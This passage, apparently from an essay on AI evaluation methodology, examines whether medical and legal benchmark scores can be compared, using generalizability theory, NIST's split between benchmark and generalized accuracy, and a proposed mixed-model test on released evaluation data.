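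Adding items would hardly raise the two coefficients, which would reach 0.77 and 0.43 with an unlimited number. Spreading the same 1,000 items over ten fields would raise them to 0.93 and 0.78.

A medical product and a legal product are harder to compare if each took only its own field's test. For a score from one field, Φ falls to 0.27. If all the variation is normally distributed, the product that is better overall would have the lower score about a third of the time.

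These figures apply when medicine and law are treated as a sample from many possible fields. A buyer who cares only about these two can treat them as fixed, so that a system's particular strength in either one counts as quality instead of error. For systems that took both tests, the coefficient for the average of the two scores is then 0.98. The field variance is also hard to estimate from only two fields, because the estimate is based on a single difference.

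Research on language models has also found that rankings can be stable when scores are not. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to choose between pairs of legitimate actions that reflected different cultural values. The order of the models stayed largely the same across topics, assigned roles and languages, but their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. The study measured values, so the shift may be a different size for dependability. Didenko and colleagues also cite an analysis in which asking each question 20 times instead of once raised a generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Repetition reduces random variation in individual answers but not the effect of which questions the tester chose.

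### Fixed questions or a sample of questions

Deciding whether to treat fields as fixed is like a choice that testers have to make about questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

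Suppose a system gets 80% on 500 medical questions and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain because another 500 questions might have been easier or harder. The standard error of the generalized figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or 1.8 percentage points. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A hospital usually needs the generalized figure because its patients will ask different questions from those on the test.

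Neither figure shows how well a medical system would do in law, because every question that a medical test could have included is medical. Φ generalizes further because it also treats the fields as a sample.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate systems' abilities and the variation between questions together, often on the log-odds scale. In the team's tests, language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the penguin task than on the fallacy task, but their results varied more from question to question. If a medical and a legal test differed in this way, the two fields could need different precautions despite equal scores. Repeating questions would catch more of the errors in the field with less consistent answers,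 while the other field would need a list of the question types that models tend to get wrong.

### A test on released data

Analysts could use the same kind of statistical model to test whether medical and legal results are comparable. They would need individual answers from many AI models, each tested on items in both fields. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ReEval*, the data behind the study by Truong and colleagues, has results for 183 models on 84,327 items, including items on medicine and law. Only 37% of the model-item pairs have a result, so the analysis would have to use models with enough answers in both fields. The items would also need demand ratings. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* has ratings for its own 16,108 items, and analysts could apply the same rubrics to items without ratings.

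The test could work as follows:

1. Remove items with faulty answer keys, and keep only one of any group of AI models with nearly identical answers.
2. Rate every medical and legal item on the ADeLe scales.
3. Check whether separate medical and legal traits predict held-out answers better than a single trait does.
4. Fit a statistical model in which the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − D − e − L × (γ + u). D is the difficulty that the demand ratings predict, e is the rest of the item's difficulty, and L is 1 for legal items and 0 for medical ones. Gamma (γ) is how much lower the log-odds are in law at the same level of demand, and u is how far a particular AI model departs from that average.
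5. Repeat the analysis for different model families, sizes and release dates.

The analyst should decide in advance how large a γ would matter. A limit of 0.2 would be reasonable, because a change of that size moves a score of 80% by about three points. The possible results would then have these meanings:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| One trait is enough, γ is within ±0.2, and u hardly varies | Evidence for comparability |
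| One trait is enough and u hardly varies, but γ is large | The ranking of models carries over, but the level of their scores doesn't |
| u varies widely, or γ changes between groups of models | Evidence against any fixed conversion between the fields |
| Two traits predict clearly better | Evidence that the medical and legal items measure different things |

In the second case, the identification problem would remain, because the ratings might understate how hard legal items are.

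The test would need many items. If e has a standard deviation of 1.5 and there are 500 items per field, the 95% confidence interval for γ is about ±0.19. Even if γ were zero, the interval would rarely fit within the limits. With 2,000 items per field, the interval would shrink to about ±0.09.

A good result would still depend on the assumption that the ratings mean the same thing in both fields. Analysts could check this assumption by giving doctors and lawyers a sample of items from their own fields. If lawyers passed 80% of legal items at level 3 and doctors passed only 50% of medical items at that level, the ratings would be suspect.

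The released data also limit what the test could show. The strongest models in ReEval, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date. Most items are exam-style questions, so the result would apply to accuracy but not to hallucinations or refusals. A new round of testing should include current models with and without web search. In Fan and colleagues' results, web search changed one model's gap between medicine and law by more than ten times the proposed limit.
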